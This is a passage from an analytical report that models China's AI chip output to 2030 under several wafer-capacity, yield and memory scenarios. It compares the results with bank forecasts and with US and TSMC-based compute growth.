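The table also assumes that capacity is constant all year and that chips take no time to make, which overstates output in the two cases with rapid growth. Suppose capacity rises by equal amounts each year from 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 to 150,000 at the end of 2030, and each chip takes six months to make. Chips finished in 2030 would then come from an average of 127,000 wafers a month, and the expansion total would fall to 13.5 million H100-equivalents. Under the same assumptions, growth from 100,000 to 500,000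 wafers a month would reduce the target total to 47 million.

A utilization of 90% is slightly below the 93.7% that James reports for SMIC as a whole in the second quarter of 2026. The shrinking-fleet case assumes 80%, which may count some scanner downtime twice because the fall to 40,000 wafers already includes it. At 90%, that case's total would be 1.6 million.

Even the shrinking-fleet total is higher than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, and Huawei is using up foreign dies and memory to reach that figure. Losing ASML's support would therefore severely slow the growth of China's chip output, but would not necessarily push it below its current level.

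### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from the steady case, which gives 7.7 million H100-equivalents.

| Input | Low value | H100-equivalents | High value | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 40,000 | 3.9 million | 150,000 | 14.5 million |
| Share for AI | 30% | 4.6 million | 70% | 10.8 million |
| Yield | 35% | 5.4 million | 67% | 10.3 million |
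| Utilization | 80% | 6.9 million | 97% | 8.3 million |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% increase in any of them raises output by 10%. Wafer capacity affects the 2030 estimate most because it has the widest plausible range. Utilization matters least because SMIC's lines are already nearly full.

Capacity matters more for the 2030 estimates than it did for 2025, when assumptions about yields and wafer share changed estimates of Huawei's output by a factor of nine and the choice of capacity estimate changed them by only a factor of two. Smaller dies have since made very low yields less likely, and the capacity forecasts diverge more in later years. Yield could still matter as much as capacity if SMIC made no progress. At a 20% yield, the figure that press reports repeatedly gave for older chips, the steady case would produce only 3.1 million H100-equivalents.

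The share of wafers used for AI is the easiest input to change quickly, because the government can change it without buying more machines. Nikkei Asia's sources say that after Huawei, officials give priority to Cambricon, then Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the server maker Sugon and smaller designers. Raising the AI share from 50% to 70% in the steady case would add 3.1 million H100-equivalents. It would leave about 22,000 wafers a month for everything else, still more than the roughly 13,000 that SMIC's phone processors appear to need.

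### Inputs that change together

The sensitivity table understates the uncertainty, because one event can change several inputs at once. A servicing ban would keep scanners out of use for longer and also let the alignment between layers drift. If it cut capacity in the steady case from 80,000 to 70,000 wafers a month and yield from 50% to 45%, output would be 6.1 million H100-equivalents, whereas either change alone would leave it near 7 million. If SMIC also had to run so few test wafers that its yield never rose above 35%, output would be 4.7 million.

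If SMIC replaced its lost scanners with machines from memory makers, it would raise one limit on finished accelerators by lowering the other.

Expansion itself lowers the average yield, because engineers have to adjust each new line before it performs as well as an established one. Chinese-made scanners would make this harder. If the original 80,000 wafers in the expansion case yielded 55% but the 70,000 new ones yielded only 40%, the average would be 48%. Output would then be 13.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 15.9 million.

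Chinese toolmakers can do some early testing outside SMIC. Nikkei Asia reports that JHICC, a blacklisted memory company, has become a key base for trying out domestic equipment and materials on a working line. This should catch basic faults before the machines reach SMIC, but testing how well they handle 7 nm layers requires a 7 nm line.

N+4 may also have low yields when SMIC introduces it, since TechInsights gave the newness of N+3 as one reason to expect low yields on large dies. N+4 also needs more patterning. If it took 20% more scanner time per wafer and scanners were limiting production, SMIC would process one-sixth fewer wafers, which would cancel the 20% gain in density.

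Better yields on AI chips could also raise the share of SMIC's advanced-node capacity used to make them. Large AI dies yield poorly, which has given SMIC a commercial reason to make phone processors instead, but that reason weakens as yields improve.

Officials could also respond to a shortage by giving AI chips a larger share of advanced wafers. In the shrinking-fleet case, doubling that share to 60% would raise output to 2.9 million H100-equivalents and leave 12,800 wafers a month for other uses, almost exactly what the phone processors need. The original shrinking-fleet total therefore seems unlikely, because it depends on China still giving most of its advanced wafers to other products after losing much of its lithography support.

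### When memory sets the limit

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would have enough memory to make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. With a 20% gain from N+4, each good die is worth 0.3 H100-equivalents, so Huawei would need 40 million to 60 million good dies. At a 50% yield, a wafer provides 71.5 good dies. To match the memory supply, SMIC would have to process 47,000 to 70,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips, or 58,000 to 87,000 if a fifth of packages failed.

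The steady case provides 36,000 AI wafers a month, the expansion case 67,500, and the target case 225,000. If the memory range applied to all of China's AI chips, logic would limit output in the shrinking-fleet and steady cases, memory would limit it in the target case, and the two would be roughly balanced in the expansion case.

The range covers only Huawei, while the four cases include every designer. If Huawei kept the roughly two-thirds share of China's HBM that Epoch AI forecasts for 2028, and other designers used theirs equally well, HBM would limit national output to between 18 million and 27 million H100-equivalents. Logic would then be the tighter limit in the expansion case too.

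The next table shows how Epoch AI's range changes under less generous assumptions about memory. It scales the range by the number of HBM wafers and by the memory each H100-equivalent needs. The lowest wafer count, 147,000 a month, assumes that 30% of CXMT's DRAM capacity goes to HBM. Patel and colleagues expected that capacity to total 490,000 wafers a month in 2030.

| HBM wafers a month | Memory per H100-equivalent | Huawei's limit | National limit | Cases that memory limits |
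|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 96 GB | 12–18 million | 18–27 million | Target |
| 420,000 | 96 GB | 8–13 million | 13–19 million | Target, perhaps expansion |
| 300,000 | 96 GB | 6–9 million | 9–14 million | Target and expansion |
| 600,000 | 288 GB | 4–6 million | 6–9 million | Target, expansion, perhaps steady |
| 147,000 | 96 GB | 3–4 million | 4–7 million | Target, expansion and steady |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Patel and colleagues made that forecast in September 2025, and SemiAnalysis has since raised its estimate of CXMT's capacity in 2026 by more than a third. The middle rows seem more realistic for a company that was not yet making HBM in volume in late 2026. On those assumptions, memory would limit output if SMIC reached 150,000 wafers a month, but probably not if it stayed at 80,000.

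The figure of 96 GB per H100-equivalent also depends on packaging, because it assumes an Ascend 980 eight times as fast as the 950. At the 950's computing power per square millimetre, such a chip would need 6,400 mm² of logic, or about 5,300 mm² on N+4. The package would have to hold about 13 dies of the 950's size, compared with two in the 950. Better circuit design would reduce the number of dies. Huawei could also use fewer, larger dies, but their yields would be lower.

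A package that large would be much harder to assemble. If the 20% loss assumed for today's packages came entirely from attaching two logic dies, only 23% of 13-die packages would survive. Some of the loss comes from other steps, so the actual failure rate should be lower, but each failure would waste far more silicon and memory. Huawei will have to improve its packaging greatly to reach the highest memory limits.

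Surplus logic dies could go into chips that use ordinary memory, like the 950PR. This could add useful capacity in the expansion case. In the target case, even the highest memory limit would leave about 38 million H100-equivalents of logic without HBM. Using all of that logic would take around 75 million 950PR-class packages, a hundred times Huawei's reported target for 2026.

### How published models compare

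Goldman Sachs comes closest to publishing a full model. If SMIC had capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and added 30,000 to 50,000 every year, as Goldman expects, its capacity would average 180,000 to 270,000 wafers a month during 2030. At Goldman's 50% yield, with 90% utilization and half the wafers used for AI chips, SMIC would make 17 million to 26 million H100-equivalents that year, more than in the expansion case.

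Goldman's headline growth rate of 46% a year gives a lower estimate. If supply grew at that rate to reach 410,000 wafers a month in 2035, it would be about 62,000 in 2030. That would provide 13 million H100-equivalents if the wafer figures are already adjusted for yield and half the supply goes to AI. The two estimates differ because Goldman expects SMIC to add most of its capacity before 2032, so supply would grow faster than the ten-year average at first and more slowly later.

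Goldman also expects Chinese demand for advanced wafers to grow 17% a year to 619,000 a month in 2035, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. If growth is constant, demand would be about 282,000 a month in 2030, and domestic supply of 62,000 would meet 22% of it.

Morgan Stanley expects much less. index.vn reports that the bank estimated China produced about 8,000 wafers a month at 12 nm and below in 2023 and expected 50,000 in 2030, with yields of around 50%. At 90% utilization, that would provide 4.8 million H100-equivalents if half the wafers went to AI, or 9.7 million if the bank was counting only wafers for AI chips. The steady case lies between these two figures.

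| Forecast for 2030 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, half of wafers for AI | 4.8 million |
| Morgan Stanley, all wafers for AI | 9.7 million |
| Goldman Sachs, constant growth in supply | 13 million |
| Goldman Sachs, yearly capacity additions | 17–26 million |

These conversions use the Ascend 950's specifications and ignore memory, so neither bank has endorsed the totals. The forecasts range from well below the steady case to well above the expansion case. No bank's forecast is close to the target case.

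The American Enterprise Institute's lithography study estimates what China's scanners could print but does not project output to 2030. The institute published a broader compute model, *Voltcraft*, in August 2026. Its co-author Ryan Fedasiuk told the podcast Faster, Please! that China could meet a third of its demand for computing power by 2028. He expected China to produce frontier AI chips in volume by 2031 or 2032.

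Fedasiuk's forecast for 2028 is more optimistic than Goldman's growth rates imply. At those rates, domestic supply would not reach a third of demand until about 2032. Goldman includes phone chips, which could explain part of the difference. Fedasiuk also warned that the results depend on whether one measures the number of chips, their power draw or their computing performance.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* models ownership of AI chips instead of output. It assumes that China will have about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2031, which can include imported chips and chips bought years earlier. That share is compatible with several of the four cases, depending on how many foreign chips China can buy. The forecast measures capacity in gigawatts, so China's share of computing performance would be lower than 15% if its chips were less efficient than those used elsewhere.

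TechInsights considers a strategy in which SMIC and other foundries double their wafer capacity and Huawei relies on smaller dies and advanced packaging. Doubling SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 would give 90,000 wafers a month, slightly more than in the steady case.

### Whether China could reach 500,000 wafers a month

Nikkei Asia's report does not specify whether its wafer figures are monthly or annual. Tom's Hardware reads them as monthly, which is much more likely. If they were annual, the full 600,000 wafers would equal 50,000 a month, the same as Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030. But current output of under 20,000 wafers would then be less than 1,700 a month, far too little for the phone processors SMIC already makes.

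China could have enough immersion scanners to meet a target of 500,000 wafers a month if it used most of them for advanced logic. If each wafer needs 40 immersion passes, an ASML scanner can process about 4,000 wafers a month, so the target requires 125 machines. At 100 passes, it requires about 313. China has several hundred immersion scanners, but it also uses them to make memory and 28 nm chips. Making AI chips at the target rate would also require far more memory than China is likely to have.

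Buying enough scanners would also be difficult. If SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2026, China must add capacity for another 110,000 a month each year to reach 500,000 by the end of 2030. That would take 28 to 69 scanners a year for advanced logic. If China can import about 70 a year, advanced logic would need between 40% and nearly all of them. Chinese-made scanners could meet some of this need, but the AI Futures Project argues that any forecast of commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the 2020s needs strong justification.

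Recent growth is much slower than the target requires. According to Zhang's account of SMIC's third-quarter results, published in November 2026, the company added the equivalent of about 9,000 300 mm wafers of monthly capacity in three months, an annual rate of 36,000. That figure includes older processes. The target would require growth three times as fast, all of it at advanced nodes, and each new line would need etching, deposition and measurement tools as well as scanners.

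China could come close only if ASML kept selling and servicing immersion scanners, Chinese machines took over most 28 nm work within two or three years, and Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs became producers on SMIC's scale. Patel and colleagues give some reason to take the Huawei-linked fabs seriously. They describe massive cleanroom construction and think Huawei could equip these fabs partly by diverting some of the more than $30 billion worth of imported tools.

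Yield would be another obstacle. One person with knowledge of SMIC told Nikkei Asia that the key bottleneck was still the quality and quantity of its output. The target case assumes that SMIC and several inexperienced companies all reach a 67% yield while expanding at record speed. At a 35% yield, 500,000 wafers a month would still provide 34 million H100-equivalents, but each good chip would require almost twice as much silicon.

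China may also have little use for so many wafers by 2030. At 90% utilization and a 67% yield, the target of 500,000 wafers a month would provide about 300,000 wafers' worth of good chips, slightly more than the 282,000 that Goldman's growth rate implies for all Chinese demand. Half the target, at a 50% yield, would provide 24 million H100-equivalents, enough to use up almost all the HBM in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Reaching the full target would make sense mainly if China planned to export large numbers of chips or found a way to run AI models well on ordinary memory.

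## Comparison with US and TSMC-based AI compute

China could make several times as many AI chips in 2030 as it does now and still fall further behind the United States. American companies design most of the world's accelerators, TSMC manufactures most of them, and both the number of chips and the computing power per chip are growing quickly.

### Production, stock and access

McGuire and Epoch AI provide the most detailed comparisons. Both measure the computing power of the chips that companies make each year, rather than the stock of chips installed in a country or the computing power its companies can use.

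China's share of the world's installed AI computing power is larger than its share of production because it has imported many chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. China's own chipmakers account for only about 3% of new computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in a further 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total.

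Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts their remote access to foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Legal imports are small for now. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia calls itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market and expects no revenue from it. But a change of policy could add more computing power than years of progress at SMIC. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

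### McGuire's scenarios to 2027

McGuire published two scenarios for Huawei in December 2025. The median case follows the high end of public estimates for 2025, and the high case doubles it. Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year in both scenarios, more slowly than in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
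| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025. Their total computing power only triples, from about 640,000 to 2 million H100-equivalents, because McGuire assumes that Huawei switches from the 910C to the weaker 950. The rounded percentages imply that the total for Nvidia's chips grows about eightfold, from 13 million to 100 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes only slightly more than twice as many chips, so most of this growth comes from better chips.

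McGuire's assumptions for 2026 have held up fairly well. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips is halfway between the two cases, and its estimate of 5.9 million Nvidia chips is somewhat below McGuire's. McGuire's 2027 total for Nvidia now looks about a year too early. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to approach 100 million H100-equivalents only in 2028, and reports that some systems using Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip have slipped to that year. If Nvidia's output grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and 2028, it would be about 48 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Huawei's share in the high case would then be 4% instead of 2%.

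### Epoch AI's comparison to 2028

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 0.88 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power on average, so its output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, this rises only to 6%.

For 2028, Epoch AI expects about 1 million H100-equivalents from Huawei and nearly 100 million from Nvidia. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's share doubles from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. Its 2026 share is 4% if chips with foreign HBM or no HBM are included, but the 2028 total leaves those chips out, so the 4% and 1% figures are not comparable. If Huawei also made 750,000 chips like the 950PR in 2028, its share would be about 1.4%.

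Epoch AI breaks the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors that multiply together: how much usable HBM each company gets, and how much computing power it attaches to each gigabyte. The table shows Nvidia's advantage when Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200× | About 100× |
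| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

China's growing HBM production closes most of the gap in memory supply by 2028, but Nvidia's better chips offset much of that gain. Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, with its share rising from 1.4% to 3.2%. Bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so being several years behind hurts Huawei less there. Bandwidth is also the better measure of capacity for generating text.

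The 2028 ratio depends heavily on how much memory each Rubin Ultra has. Early reports put this at 1 TB, but Nvidia has since explored versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If the chip had 384 GB and HBM supply stayed the same, Nvidia could make a third fewer chips. Its output would fall to roughly 67 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's share would rise to 1.5%.

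Foreign memory would not close the gap either. In Epoch AI's extreme smuggling case, Huawei's 2028 output reaches 11% of Nvidia's. In the optimistic memory case, Huawei's 2030 output would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected 2028 output.

### Other chip designers

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out large producers on both sides. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025.

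| Designer | H100-equivalents, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million |
| Google | 976,000 |
| AMD | 226,000 |
| Amazon | 221,000 |
| Huawei | 132,000 |

The four American companies together shipped 4.38 million H100-equivalents, 48% more than Nvidia alone. Huawei's shipments were 4.5% of Nvidia's and 3% of the American total. McGuire separately estimated that Google's 2025 chips had 34% of the computing power of Nvidia's, almost the same ratio as in the table.

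McGuire calculated that 300,000 Cambricon 590 chips would add 12% to Huawei's high-case computing power in 2025. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at about 80%, so all Chinese designers would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Huawei's share of China's HBM falls to about two-thirds by 2028, other designers would add roughly 50% to Huawei's output. Google, AMD and Amazon add about the same proportion to Nvidia's, so the ratio for 2028 stays near 1%.

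Some Chinese designers have competitive chips. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar's Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected measures in the company's own results. But a good design adds to Chinese production only if a Chinese fab can make it, and TSMC manufactures some of Iluvatar's chips.

### The Horinger data center

Satellite images provide a partial check on these production estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centers. They counted the cooling units on its buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales four months before each building opened to estimate which chips would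 fill it.

The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). The site's 910Cs are about 11% of all that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Cottier and Bye consider this share plausible, and a share of half would have suggested that the sales estimates were too low. The check is not fully independent, because the mix of chips comes from the same estimates, and it can't show who made the dies.

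SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, about 14 times as much as Horinger. On paper, this is more than the combined computing power of the 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which is equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, 74% more than in August 2026. The capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued, it would grow nearly sixfold over the same 18 months, and Horinger's capacity would fall from 7% of the largest site's to about 2%. Huawei may spread its chips over more campuses, so comparing individual sites doesn't measure China's total capacity.

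### TSMC's expansion and a US path to 2030

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity is therefore a useful guide to how fast American output can grow. Its main packaging process for AI chips is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

| Year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
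| 2024 | Over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 |
| End of 2026 | Over 130,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000, or up to 260,000 in optimistic forecasts |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

The figures to 2027 come from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which reports what equipment makers say about TSMC's plans. The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The Taiwanese site TechNews reports that Mizuho Securities expects slightly more for 2026, at 140,000 wafers. These wafers carry interposers, not transistors, so the numbers are not comparable with SMIC's wafer starts.

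Demand still exceeds this capacity. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS supply "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports shortages in die production too, at TSMC's two most advanced nodes, where Nvidia and Apple take most of the capacity and Amazon's share is growing at 3 nm. TSMC has begun an expansion that *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) calls unprecedented, with several fabs starting 2 nm production.

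TSMC's packaging plan is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a Rubin Ultra has 19 times the computing power of an Ascend 950, or about 9.5 H100-equivalents. Nvidia would need 10.5 million Rubin Ultras to reach 100 million H100-equivalents, 80% more chips than it makes in 2026. TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity over the same period, which would be enough if Nvidia kept its share and the packages did not grow much larger.

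Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia ends in 2028, so extending it to 2030 requires assumptions. If other American designers keep adding 48% to Nvidia's output, the US total will be about 34 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 150 million in 2028. If growth then slows to 41% a year, the rate at which TSMC plans to expand CoWoS between the end of 2026 and 2028, US-designed chips would provide 300 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This extension is cautious because it assumes no further improvement in computing power per packaging wafer.

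The 2026 figure also fits an older forecast. The *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 with the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25 times a year from 10 million H100-equivalents, which implies about 51 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million in early 2026, and adding 34 million gives about 49 million. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown faster than the *Compute Forecast* rate since 2022, at 3.3 times a year.

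### How fast China would have to grow

The annual growth that China needs to reach a given share of US output in 2030 is:

annual growth factor = (target share × US output in 2030 ÷ Chinese output in 2026)^(1/4)

China's output of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 is 3.2% of the US total. To reach 10% of a US total of 300 million in 2030, China would have to make 30 million, about 27 times as much as in 2026. Its output would have to multiply by about 2.3 every year for four years. The table gives the annual growth factor for other shares and other US paths.

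| US output in 2030 | To keep 3.2% | To reach 10% | To reach 25% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million, no growth after 2026 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 150 million, no growth after 2028 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 300 million, slower growth after 2028 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 650 million, same growth rate to 2030 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

On the 300 million path, China would have to increase its output by 72% a year just to keep its present share. The steady case in the previous section gives 7.7 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is seven times China's 2026 output but only 2.6% of the US total. The expansion case would reach about 5% of the US total, and even the official wafer target would reach only 22%.

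Reaching 10% with the expansion case's yields and chip designs would take about 280,000 advanced wafers a month and slightly more HBM than Epoch AI's optimistic case allows for all Chinese designers. Reaching 25% would take about 700,000 wafers a month, more than the highest reading of the official target. Better chip designs would reduce these requirements, but American designers are improving their chips too.

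American output can grow in more ways than Chinese output. TSMC can make more packages, put more silicon in each one and print that silicon more densely. It plans to increase its largest package from 5.5 times a scanner's maximum exposure area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. SMIC and its packaging partners can also make more and larger packages, but without EUV they gain little from density. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 7 times as fast as Huawei's in 2026 and 17.5 times as fast in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be its first chip to come close to the B200, which Nvidia launched in late 2024.

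Huawei has since accelerated its roadmap and now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from the fourfold improvement its earlier plan implied (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Part of the gain comes from designing chips for less precise arithmetic, which is faster and increasingly common in AI development. If this let Huawei attach twice as much computing power to each gigabyte of memory in 2028, its output from Chinese-made HBM would rise to about 2% of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

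### Paper specifications, software and clusters

Any comparison of rated speeds depends on the number format. Nvidia's B300 is about 5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 8-bit arithmetic but 6.75 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic.

The available tests suggest that specifications overstate the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest about 80%. If all Ascends fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 660,000 H100s in practice and would drop to 2.9% of Nvidia's. One company's tests of one chip are weak evidence for this adjustment, and the 950 may fall short by less because it is easier to program.

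Software accounts for much of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. However, Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If the claim is correct, Chinese chips can already support large training runs.

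Epoch AI also sees a way for Huawei to catch up on software. Chinese AI companies are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to fix problems in Huawei's tools, and their work could guide the design of its next chips. But better software can only bring a chip closer to its maximum speed, not raise that maximum. If software improvements doubled the useful output of every Ascend and Nvidia's chips did not improve, Nvidia would still produce 13 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.

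Huawei's large clusters are a stronger argument against comparing individual chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes planned systems of 15,488 chips linked by optical cables. Some AI models consist of many specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, so weaker chips can work well together.

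Communication between chips limits this approach. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's 8,192-chip system has 8 pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Messages between distant chips travel over shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this congestion slows the system.

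Linking chips into clusters can make each chip more useful, but it does not increase the total number available, and clusters use up chips quickly. McGuire calculates that Huawei's high-case production through 2027 would fill fewer than 5,000 of its 384-chip systems and about 600 of its 8,192-chip systems, while Nvidia's would fill almost 300,000 racks.

### Demand in China and limits on US growth

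China might not need to match American production if its companies needed less computing power, and they do have fewer paying customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. McGuire writes that American cloud companies were also investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors in 2025, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027.

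Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than low demand. McGuire regards the shortage as the main reason for the difference. Huawei's decision to postpone its global launch supports this view, since Shilov reports that orders within China already exceeded its supply. Chinese demand therefore seems unlikely to limit production in the next few years, although it could if output reached the official target.

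Electricity could slow the United States more than China. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Abundant power lets China run inefficient chips but does not help it make more of them. China also needs the extra power. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that a new building with Ascend 950s will use about 3.6 kilowatts of server power per H100-equivalent, up from 2.1 in the buildings already running.

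Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips provide 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as their predecessor, Blackwell. If that held for all workloads, buying Rubin instead of Blackwell would allow the compute added each year to grow more than fourfold without adding electricity any faster. The US path requires growth of 4.4 times between 2026 and 2028. However, the 2026 starting point already includes some Rubin chips, and Nvidia's claim may not apply to every task, so electricity supply could still delay part of that growth.

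TSMC's shortages and the smaller memory planned for the Rubin Ultra suggest that memory and packaging are tighter limits in the near term. Equipment for new packaging lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. A disruption in Taiwan would do far more damage than any of these shortages, because TSMC still packages most of its AI chips there.

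American growth also depends on investors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and expected its data-center capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. If a lack of funding held US production at its 2026 level of 34 million H100-equivalents, China would produce 23% as much as the US in 2030 in the steady case and 47% as much in the expansion case. If US production grew through 2028 and then stopped growing, those figures would be 5% and 11%.
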